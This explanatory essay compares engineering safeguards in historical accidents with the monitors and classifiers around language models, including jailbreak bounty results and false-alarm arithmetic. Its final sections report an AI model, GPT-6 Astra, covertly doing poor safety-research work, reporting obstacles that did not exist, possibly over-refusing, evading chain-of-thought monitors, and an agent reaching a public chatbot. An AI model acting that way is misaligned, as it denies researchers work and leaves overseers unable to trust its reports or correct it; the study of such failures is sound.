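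In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars for a software update that enlarged the warnings and tightened the checks that run just after a driver switches Autopilot on. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. By January 2026, nearly 99% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

Tesla could have addressed one of the problems by restricting where Autopilot works. It designed Autopilot's steering mainly for highways without junctions, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In July 2023, a Tesla hit a lorry turning across a rural highway in Virginia, and someone died. An interlock could have kept Autopilot off on that road. The recall instead made the attention checks stricter near traffic lights and other traffic controls, which lets drivers keep using Autopilot there but still relies on them to respond.

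NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update worked (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars. Testers who covered the cabin camera found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. One new feature made it more obvious when the automated steering had switched off, but it was optional, and drivers could disable it while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Transport Topics that Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with (*NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*).

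Judging the update from twenty crashes requires knowing how far the cars had driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a rough comparison. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), no public version of Tesla's first response exists because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. As of late 2026, the inquiry still appears to be open, with no published conclusion.

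Independent studies suggest that such monitors change what drivers do without necessarily making them watch the road. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles with Autopilot. After the first week, they let warnings escalate 64% less often. They may have become more attentive or learned how quickly to touch the wheel. About half the warnings came when a driver already had a hand on the wheel, so many could have been false alarms.

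In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed where drivers looked before and after switching Autopilot off on 290 occasions. The drivers looked at the road less before they took over than afterwards. Some of that difference would occur anyway, because people tend to take over when the road needs their attention.

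### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

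| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" and predicted no collision |
| 1.5 | It classed her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
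| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's label, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also didn't account for people crossing outside marked crossings.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. This fear was reasonable, since in 25 of the test fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had hit an Uber car from behind, although the NTSB doesn't say that needless braking caused them. But if full braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car was designed not to brake fully even to reduce the impact. Uber was relying on the operator, who had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The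 NTSB named distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause. A camera inside the car had recorded the operator's glances, but Uber didn't supervise its operators properly, though it had the tools to do so.

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched both off whenever its computer was driving. Uber did this because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to rank commands from two systems. The braking problem was similar to the one Musk raised about which sensor should take priority.

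Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph when the braking would have started, roughly the highest speed at which the system was meant to protect pedestrians. Still, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scene on a closed track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

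Uber had removed a safeguard while keeping the hazardous function, experimental software driving on public roads. If the software fails to recognise someone and the operator is looking away, emergency braking can only help, unless it brakes unnecessarily. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection and increased the risk. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available while its own system was driving, so the conflict between the two systems had a technical solution. Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times without the company finding that solution.

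## Accident investigations

The NTSB could trace the Tempe crash to specific decisions because Uber's car had recorded the seconds before impact in detail. Investigators have reconstructed failures in a reactor, several airliners, a rocket and a radiation machine just as closely. In some of these cases a safeguard caused the failure, and in others people died after a company removed a safeguard.

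### Safeguards that caused the failure

The Enrico Fermi plant in Michigan had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The sodium entered at the bottom, and a steel cone directed it up through the fuel. Late in construction, engineers screwed thin zirconium plates to the cone. Lochbaum (2013), in *Meltdown Proof*, explains that the plates were a safety upgrade in case the coolant stopped flowing and the core melted. Zirconium melts at a higher temperature than steel, so the plates were meant to help spread the molten fuel out and cool it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* adds that spreading the fuel would make it less likely to collect into a mass that could sustain a chain reaction.

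Two plates meant to limit a meltdown broke loose, and the sodium carried them up towards the core. One blocked about 97% of the flow to two fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods). On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising the power, the blockage caused about 40% of one assembly and 25% of the other to melt.

The plant's thermometers had shown abnormal temperatures before the accident, but nobody acted on the readings in time. In June, sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 20–25% hotter than expected, and in August it was 40–47% hotter than the rest. Lochbaum criticises the staff for moving fuel assemblies around instead of finding the cause.

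Engineers did not identify the first loose plate until January 1968. *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (Costello, 1968) describes how they then considered either removing the other plates or fixing them in place with a tool that uses an explosive charge to drive nails into steel. The nailing worked in a trial, but the engineers dropped it because they were making good progress on their removal tools. When they drained the sodium, they found the second loose plate. In a later issue of the same series, Costello (1969) judges this plate the more likely cause of the blockage because it had a broader flat surface. The engineers used an electric arc to melt the screw heads on the remaining four plates.

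The plant's owners never replaced the plates because, according to Lochbaum, later analysis showed that a complete loss of coolant flow was impossible. Removing them therefore didn't make the reactor less safe. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) also lists two new monitors and new guards to keep the fuel inlets from being blocked. One monitor was designed to check the reactor's behaviour every five seconds and alert operators to small deviations. Touran (2022) notes that most reactors of this type have since had inlets with holes in the sides, which a loose plate can't easily cover. This design protects against any loose object, whether or not anyone detects it.

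The plates would pass the test of assuming the worst about the rest of the system, because they could help only after the core had melted. Designers also have to ask what happens when a safeguard itself breaks.

The safeguard on American Airlines Flight 903 didn't malfunction. On 12 May 1997, the crew of the Airbus A300 levelled off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida. They believed the autothrottle was holding their speed at 210 knots, but it wasn't engaged. The aircraft slowed to about 170 knots, stalled, rolled steeply left and right, and fell more than 3,000 feet. During the fall, the main flight displays went blank for two to three seconds.

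NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998) explains why the pilots lost accurate readings. The computers that drove the displays also checked whether their data were believable. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees a second, for example, a computer treated the data as suspect, reset itself and ran a test. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so a check meant to protect pilots from false readings removed accurate ones when, in the first officer's words, "the situation was at its gravest". The crew still had their small standby instruments and recovered, but one passenger was seriously hurt.

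The NTSB (1997) attributed the emergency to the crew rather than the monitor, naming their failure to maintain airspeed and their poor stall recovery technique as the probable cause. Investigators asked for software that wouldn't reset the displays during such an upset, but they didn't ask Airbus to remove the check. They also asked that pilots be taught in the meantime that the screens might go blank.

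Littlewood and Rushby use this airliner as a warning about monitors. It also shows that their risk bound is simplified, because the bound assumes the same average harm for every false alarm. Losing the displays for two seconds would hardly matter in level flight. But a monitor that looks for unusual readings will tend to raise false alarms in unusual situations, when they do the most harm.

A second safeguard on Flight 903, like the first, suited ordinary flight better than the emergency. The A300's rudder limiter reduces how far the rudder can turn, from 30 degrees at low speed to 9.3 degrees at 250 knots, because a large movement at high speed can overload the tail. According to the NTSB (2022), the rudder went past its limit on this flight because the limiter could keep up only with moderate changes of speed, and the aircraft was gaining speed quickly as it fell while someone was apparently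 pushing hard on the pedals.

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 affected far more people. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program running there can observe almost everything, but a serious error in it stops the whole computer.

That morning, CrowdStrike sent out a detection rule that relied on 21 pieces of data, but its Falcon software supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the 21st, it read past the end of the data, and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st item, so the mismatch had never caused a crash. A program checked new rules before release, but a bug in it let this one through.

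Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. A hospital with a spare computer for an important task could lose both at once if both ran Falcon.

CrowdStrike kept its Falcon monitor and added checks to it. Falcon now confirms that data exists before reading it, and CrowdStrike releases new rules in stages. If the company had first sent the faulty rule to 1% of the roughly 8.5 million computers it crashed, and had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. Microsoft has worked on a way for security software to run outside the kernel. An error there should stop only the security program, but running outside the kernel may make it harder for the program to detect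 or block an attack on the kernel itself.

### A fuel warning that the computers discarded

On 8 February 2005, one of the four engines on a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340 stopped about 11 hours into a flight from Hong Kong to London, and minutes later another began to lose power. The aircraft had enough fuel to reach London, but the fuel was in the wrong tanks.

*Report on the Incident to Airbus 340-642, G-VATL* (2007), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes a fuel system managed by two computers, one in charge and one on standby. Almost eight hours before the first engine stopped, some outputs of the computer in charge failed, so it could no longer move fuel into the tanks that fed the engines or send warnings about the problem. The standby computer didn't take over, probably because earlier faults had left it with a lower health rating than the failing one.

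A separate device also measured the fuel and could signal that a tank was low. But the computers that displayed warnings were programmed to use that signal only if both fuel computers had stopped working. One was still sending some data, so the warning computers discarded the signal. SKYbrary's *A346, en-route, near Amsterdam Netherlands, 2005*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, attributes the missing warning to inappropriate system design.

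The pilots opened valves that let the engines share fuel, and the second engine recovered. They landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines. Later bench tests found nothing wrong with the fuel computers, the backup device or the warning computers.

False alarms probably weakened the system before the flight began. Each fuel computer ran two processes that checked each other. Their clocks weren't synchronised, so they often disagreed and produced a fault message. Crews no longer had to log a single in-flight fault if a reset cleared it, and mechanics returned the aircraft to service if it passed a test after a reset. Under these practices, crews and mechanics could easily mistake a real fault for another false alarm.

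The AAIB asked Airbus to make the backup signal trigger a warning whatever state the fuel computers were in. It also asked regulators to require an independent low-fuel warning on large airliners. European rules already required one on small aeroplanes and helicopters, which are much simpler. Counting safeguards would not have revealed this fault, because the A340 had a backup device that would have given its signal. To find such a fault, a designer has to trace the signal to the pilot and check what could stop it.

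### The function that Ariane 5 didn't need

Ariane 5, a European rocket, made its first flight on 4 June 1996, carrying four scientific satellites and no crew. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it swerved and broke up. An inquiry led by the French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software inherited from Ariane 4.

The software ran in the unit that measured the rocket's position and motion. One of its functions aligned the unit before launch and did nothing useful afterwards. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that they could stop a countdown in its last seconds and resume without waiting at least 45 minutes to realign the unit. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need the feature, but engineers kept the function because they were reluctant to change software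 that worked.

Ariane 5 built up sideways speed much faster than Ariane 4, so a number in the alignment function grew past 32,767, the largest value the program had room to store. The engineers had identified seven numbers that might overflow in this way and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, partly to save computing time and partly because they thought these numbers couldn't grow that large, which was true on Ariane 4.

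A safeguard then made the fault catastrophic. The unit was designed to shut itself down when it detected an error, so that an identical backup could take over. This design makes sense when parts fail at random, but the backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer treated the unit's error code as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

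The inquiry recommended switching the alignment function off at lift-off and, more generally, running no software in flight unless the flight needs it. It also recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate instead of stopping. The first change is a clear case for removal because the function had no benefit after lift-off. Switching it off would have been enough to save this rocket. But the two identical units would still have been vulnerable to some other shared mistake, so the second recommendation mattered too.

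### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable had to move into place first. This beam was about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment, and if it came on without the target in place, it hit the patient directly. Earlier models had hardware interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mainly on software.

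Leveson and Turner describe six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Only eleven of the machines were in use. At least three patients died from the overdoses. At the hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. An experienced typist could finish a correction within the roughly eight seconds the machine needed to set its magnets, and the software then missed it. The beam stayed at X-ray strength with no target in its way. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manuals didn't properly explain. Such messages were routine, so the operator pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again.

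A different mistake caused the overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program was supposed to check the turntable whenever a certain number wasn't zero, and it added one to that number on each pass through a loop. The number could only go up to 255, and the next addition returned it to zero, so the program skipped the check on one pass in every 256. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position. The software had a monitor for this hazard, but ordinary tests were unlikely to find the gap in it.

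In its 1983 safety analysis, the maker of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine largely left out programming mistakes and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the maker suspected a faulty switch, though it couldn't reproduce the failure. It changed how the machine sensed the turntable's position and announced that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.

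Four overdoses followed that announcement: one at Yakima in December 1985, two at Tyler in spring 1986, and one at Yakima in January 1987. The maker had removed a safeguard but kept the hazardous function, as Uber did when it switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

### The 737 MAX: remove the function or monitor it

Fermi 1 and Ariane 5 each had an unneeded part that could have been removed. The hazardous function on the Boeing 737 MAX served a purpose, and regulators' staff disagreed about whether to keep it.

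The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than older 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added MCAS, software that moves part of the tail to push the nose down, so that the aircraft would meet handling rules. The first version acted only if one sensor measured a steep angle to the airflow and another measured unusually high g-forces. It could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation and dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty angle sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly.

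This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and 189 people died. The US regulator, the FAA, estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and reminded pilots, who were in effect the monitor, how to switch off the motor that moves the tail surface. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched the motor off, but they couldn't turn the manual wheel against the forces at the speed they were flying. They switched the motor back on, MCAS acted again, and 157 people died.

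In November 2019, Jim Marko, a manager at Transport Canada, emailed colleagues at the American, European and Brazilian regulators that MCAS had to be removed. He was uneasy about the problems that kept appearing in Boeing's revised software. Transport Canada said the email reflected staff discussion, not an official position. Without MCAS, the MAX would have needed an exemption from the handling rules or some other design change.

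Boeing kept MCAS, and the FAA approved the revised version in November 2020. It compares two angle sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much. It acts only once for each steep manoeuvre, and it can move the tail only as far as pilots can counter with the control column. The sensor comparison is a monitor, and the other two changes are restrictions. Pilots also had to train in a simulator.

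When its sensors disagree, the MAX flies without MCAS, which gives Marko's argument some support. The FAA's flight tests found the aircraft stable with or without the function, so removing it might have done little harm. But a sensor disagreement leaves an aircraft without MCAS for only a few hours, and it is unlikely to need MCAS in that time. Removal would have exposed every flight to the worse handling. Nobody has published an estimate of how many accidents that would cause, so the dispute depended on how far each side trusted the software.

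Two sensors can also give the same wrong reading. In 2008, water froze in two of the three angle sensors on an Airbus A320 near Perpignan, France. Because their readings matched, the computers rejected the correct third sensor, and the aircraft crashed during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. European regulators pressed Boeing to add another source of angle data to the MAX, and a 2022 US law will eventually require one across the fleet.

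The MAX had no fatal crash between its return to service and the end of 2024. In January 2024, a panel blew out of one in flight because the factory had left out four bolts, but nobody died and MCAS was not involved. Before the grounding, there had been two fatal crashes in roughly 500,000 flights. Airlines have flown the MAX several million times since its return, and at the earlier rate, five million flights would produce about 20 fatal crashes. The changes as a whole evidently worked. The record is not enough to determine how much the sensor comparison, the restrictions and the training each contributed, or whether keeping MCAS was safer than removing it. Even five million flights without a fatal crash would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per million, several times the usual rate for modern airliners.

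### Why investigations can't give rates

Investigators can calculate an accident rate for the Boeing 737 MAX because airlines count their flights. Most other investigations lack a count of how often the system was used, so they can't produce a rate. Investigations also begin only after something has gone wrong, so they miss the cases where a safeguard prevented an accident, which makes safeguards look worse than they are.

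Suppose 1,000 plants without a certain safeguard would have 20 accidents in ten years. Adding the safeguard prevents 18 of these but causes 3 new ones, leaving 5. Investigators write reports on those 5 accidents but not on the 18 that were prevented. Someone who read only the reports would learn that the safeguard caused 60% of the accidents, but not that it cut the total by three-quarters.

The same gap affects the cases above. CrowdStrike's customers know roughly what the outage cost them, but nobody can count the attacks that Falcon kept from shutting down the same hospitals. Airbus told the NTSB that Flight 903 was the first reported case of the displays resetting during an upset. That suggests such failures were rare, but there is no count of how often the check kept false readings off the screens.

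Accident investigations also give an incomplete record of what happens when components are removed. If a company removes ten useless interlocks and one vital one, only the removal of the vital one leads to an investigation. Removing a useful but hazardous function may cause harm that no one investigates, such as the hospital pump's patients spending longer at low pressure.

People also choose which cases to retell. Engineering courses teach the Therac-25 and Ariane 5 because each has a clear lesson and a thorough public report. An accident with several minor causes rarely reaches a textbook. Once investigators know how an accident ended, the decisions that led to it look more obviously wrong than they did at the time. Famous disasters such as Bhopal also can't show how often well-maintained protection stops a leak.

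A single accident can still prove that a type of failure is possible. Fermi 1 showed that a passive metal plate can cause harm, and Ariane 5 showed that an identical backup may not protect against a software fault. Designers can check for both problems without knowing how common they are.

To learn how often safeguards prevent accidents, companies would have to record the times a safeguard worked. The Therac-20 shows how easily they can miss that evidence. At a radiation centre at the University of Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students used it, and then the trips stopped for months. The students were making unusual edits at the keyboard, and the hardware was stopping the machine when the software put it in an unsafe state. The centre's physicist worked this out only after hearing about the accidents in Tyler.

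## Monitors and classifiers around language models

Companies that run language models can keep better records of their safeguards than the users of the Therac-20 did, because every request and answer passes through the companies' computers. But their monitors have a harder task, because some users deliberately try to get past them.

A language model's dangerous skills are often useful too, so companies mostly keep them and rely on a safety stack, a series of safeguards in and around the model.

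### The layers of a safety stack

Developers first train a model to refuse dangerous requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its refusals. This training changes the hazardous component itself rather than monitoring it, but it doesn't count as removal, because the dangerous knowledge usually remains in the model and a clever prompt may bring it out. Filtering the training data, which the next section covers, comes closer to removal.

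The next two layers are monitors. An input classifier reads the user's prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful. An output classifier does the same for the model's answer, often while the model is still writing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage version. Fast classifiers pick out conversations that touch on biological and chemical risks or on computer security. A slower model then reasons about the response's content and blocks it if it is too dangerous. Some of the fast classifiers read the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it writes) instead of its text.

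AI agents need another monitor, because an agent can do damage even when the request is harmless. An agent asked to tidy a folder might delete files the user wanted to keep. OpenAI monitors Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. The monitor can pause or end the conversation, but it runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor reacts. Withholding permission to delete files would prevent the harm in the folder example.

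The last layer is account review. If an account is flagged enough times, automated systems and sometimes people examine its activity. This review is also a monitor, and it can lead to restrictions such as a ban.

OpenAI also has people respond to alarms about models in training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alarms page the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping can take longer. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident in September 2026 in which an agent that should have been working offline reached a public chatbot. The monitor raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

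### Should developers trust the model or the checks?

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that developers put too much effort into the first layer. They distinguish "safe AI", a model that people can trust by itself, from "safe use of AI", a system that stays safe when the model goes wrong.

Engineers can vouch for conventional software because they know exactly how it works. Nobody knows exactly how a large model works, so Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to treat it as an untrusted black box. Training suppresses many bad outputs, but a model has so many possible defects, each of them rare, that training will always leave some. A system built around a language model therefore can't be dependable without some external check. Bloomfield and Rushby call alignment, which means making such models reliably do what people intend, an intractable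 problem and say developers should stop attempting it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that monitors "cannot replace good alignment" and sets the goal that future models will never trigger them. It also offers some evidence that training works. OpenAI gave two models very hard security tasks that they could cheat on by breaking into the surrounding systems. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. No safeguard was blocking either model, so the improvement came from the model itself. OpenAI warns, however, that good behaviour in tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere, partly because Astra sometimes recognises a test.

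The two sides differ less in practice than in their slogans. OpenAI uses monitors around Astra, and Bloomfield and Rushby call internal tuning necessary but insufficient.

They acknowledge a difficulty with their own proposal, which calls for checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable" than the systems they monitor. Conventional software can check some AI outputs, just as Sha's program could check that a list was in order. But no simple program can decide whether an essay on viruses would help a terrorist, so the checker will usually be another learned model. The theorem on simple monitors doesn't cover learned models, so someone has to measure how well the checker works.

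A learned checker might still be more reliable than the main model because its task is narrower. It only has to detect whether a text belongs to a forbidden category, while the main model has to be helpful on every subject and still refuse the dangerous parts.

### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved

The most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids helping someone acquire restricted ones. A language model wrote example conversations of both kinds, and the researchers trained an input classifier and an output classifier on them. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates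 how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the system cuts the answer off.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One attempt seemed to succeed at first, but the classifier had correctly flagged the answer, and an error in the surrounding software let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the flag. As with the low-fuel signal on the A340, the warning was correct but didn't have the intended effect.

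The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Anthropic built an improved version. In automated tests with jailbreaks that weren't in its training data, successful attacks fell from 86% without classifiers to less than 5% with them. Refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. These modest increases were measured on the improved version, while the long human test used the prototype. Both tests compare a guarded model with an unguarded one, so they can't show whether removing the dangerous knowledge would have worked better.

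Further testing found attacks that got past the pair of classifiers. One weakness was that the output classifier didn't have access to the prompt, and some exchanges look harmful only when someone reads the prompt and answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with one classifier that processes both. The paper then reduced the computation needed by screening exchanges with a simpler check first. In the final design, that check is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the main model's activations. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. A larger classifier examines only the exchanges that the probe flags.

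Attackers tested each design. In the table, an attack is a serious success if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Serious successes | Attempts | Refusals in ordinary use | Computation (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
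| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in computation are large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain. One success in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8 per 100,000, which is higher than the first design's rate of 1.9. The prizes, questions and guarded models also changed between tests. Expert attackers outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

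The drop in refusals since 2025 is also smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

A monitor can reduce harm even when an attack gets past it, because disguising a request tends to make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Someone trying to poison people would find the model much less useful if they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

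### Why most alarms can be false

When harmful requests are rare, a monitor that wrongly flags only 0.05% of harmless requests can still produce alarms that are nearly all false. Suppose a company receives a million requests, ten of them harmful, and its monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones. It will catch nine or ten harmful requests and raise about 500 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 54 is real.

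In general:

share of alarms that are real = dh / (dh + f(1 − h))

Here h is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. If 500 of the million requests were harmful, about half the alarms from the same monitor would be real. With only ten harmful requests, catching all of them instead of 95% would barely change the share. Halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double it. (Anthropic's 0.05% includes correct refusals, so its actual false-alarm rate is somewhat lower.)

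Having a person check every alarm would be expensive. At ten million requests a day, this monitor would raise about 5,000 false alarms. If each took five minutes to check, the company would need more than 50 full-time reviewers to find about 95 harmful requests. A second automated stage helps more than human review. Anthropic's probe flagged about 55,000 requests in a million, and the larger classifier cut that to 500.

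Reviewing accounts instead of single requests also helps, because someone planning an attack will probably ask many questions. But false alarms cluster among certain harmless users, such as virologists, who routinely ask the kinds of questions a monitor is most likely to wrongly flag. These users are more likely to set off three or more false alarms in 100 requests than they would be if false alarms occurred at random, when the chance would be about 1 in 50,000.

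SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. It refused the other 4.7%, almost 100 times Anthropic's rate of 0.05%. Although the figures come from different systems, and SecureBio also counted refusals by the model itself, they suggest how much worse a specialist's experience can be than the average user's. At a 4.7% refusal rate, a researcher who sent 100 such harmless requests would have about an 85% chance of at least three refusals.

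In the same test, the stricter safeguards also blocked more harmless requests. The previous model refused only 66.2% of the harmful requests but allowed 99% of the harmless ones.

### Do the layers share blind spots?

Several layers protect much better than one only if they miss different attacks. If two layers each miss 5% of attacks and share half of those misses, 2.5% of attacks will get past both, ten times the 0.25% expected if the misses were independent. Attackers will also look for those shared misses and use them repeatedly.

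There is good reason to expect language models and their classifiers to share some mistakes. Anthropic's larger classifiers are themselves Claude models, trained on examples written by another language model. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs shared more mistakes when one model wrote them all. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training is sensible, but Knight and Leveson's programmers also worked separately and still made some of the same mistakes.

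Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe's scores had less in common with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores had with each other. This is surprising because the probe depends on the guarded model's own activations, which might seem to make it less independent than a separate classifier. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

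A likely reason is that both classifiers process the same text in similar ways, while the probe uses different information. The information a checker uses may therefore matter more than whether it comes from a different developer. The researchers chose how to weight the two scores using the same attacks they tested them on, which inflates the result, though equal weights did nearly as well. The test also can't show how often a new kind of attack would evade both checkers.

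### The work that GPT-6 Astra left undone

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a failure that involved no attacker. Staff had noticed that Astra sometimes did poor work on safety research without saying so, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that its monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of these sessions.

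OpenAI tested the suspicion by giving Astra pairs of coding tasks. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the code in each pair was technically the same. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. Its predecessor showed essentially no gap.

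OpenAI then looked for signs of the problem in Astra's chain of thought. Leaving out open refusals reduced the gap from 6 percentage points to 5. Leaving out cases where Astra wrote that it would withhold help reduced it only to 4.7. Leaving out every case where Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt reduced it to 0.75. Many safety tasks involve things that look harmful, such as training a model to evade a monitor, so Astra may have been overcautious. Telling it to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, but couldn't rule out motives that Astra didn't write down.

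The monitors had little evidence to work with because Astra usually didn't write down a decision to do less. They were like a pump monitor that shares the module's faulty sensor. A single piece of weak work doesn't prove much either, since the task may have been hard. People discovered the problem by comparing results. One project had been stuck for days with Astra, then progressed quickly when the researcher switched to another model.

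The episode supports half of Bloomfield and Rushby's argument. The gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, so training failed to remove the defect and apparently helped create it. But the external checks mostly missed the defect too.

Monitoring a chain of thought may also get harder as models improve. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning, and that it could underperform without getting caught when testers told it to. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. An unchanged monitor can therefore become less reliable when the company replaces the model it monitors.

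Nobody knows the miss rate of these monitors in everyday use. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI can't yet measure this rate confidently on open-ended real traffic. Outside testers have also found gaps in the monitoring at leading AI companies. The computation that monitoring requires is easier to measure. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its internal monitoring used about 20% as much computation as running the models it monitored.

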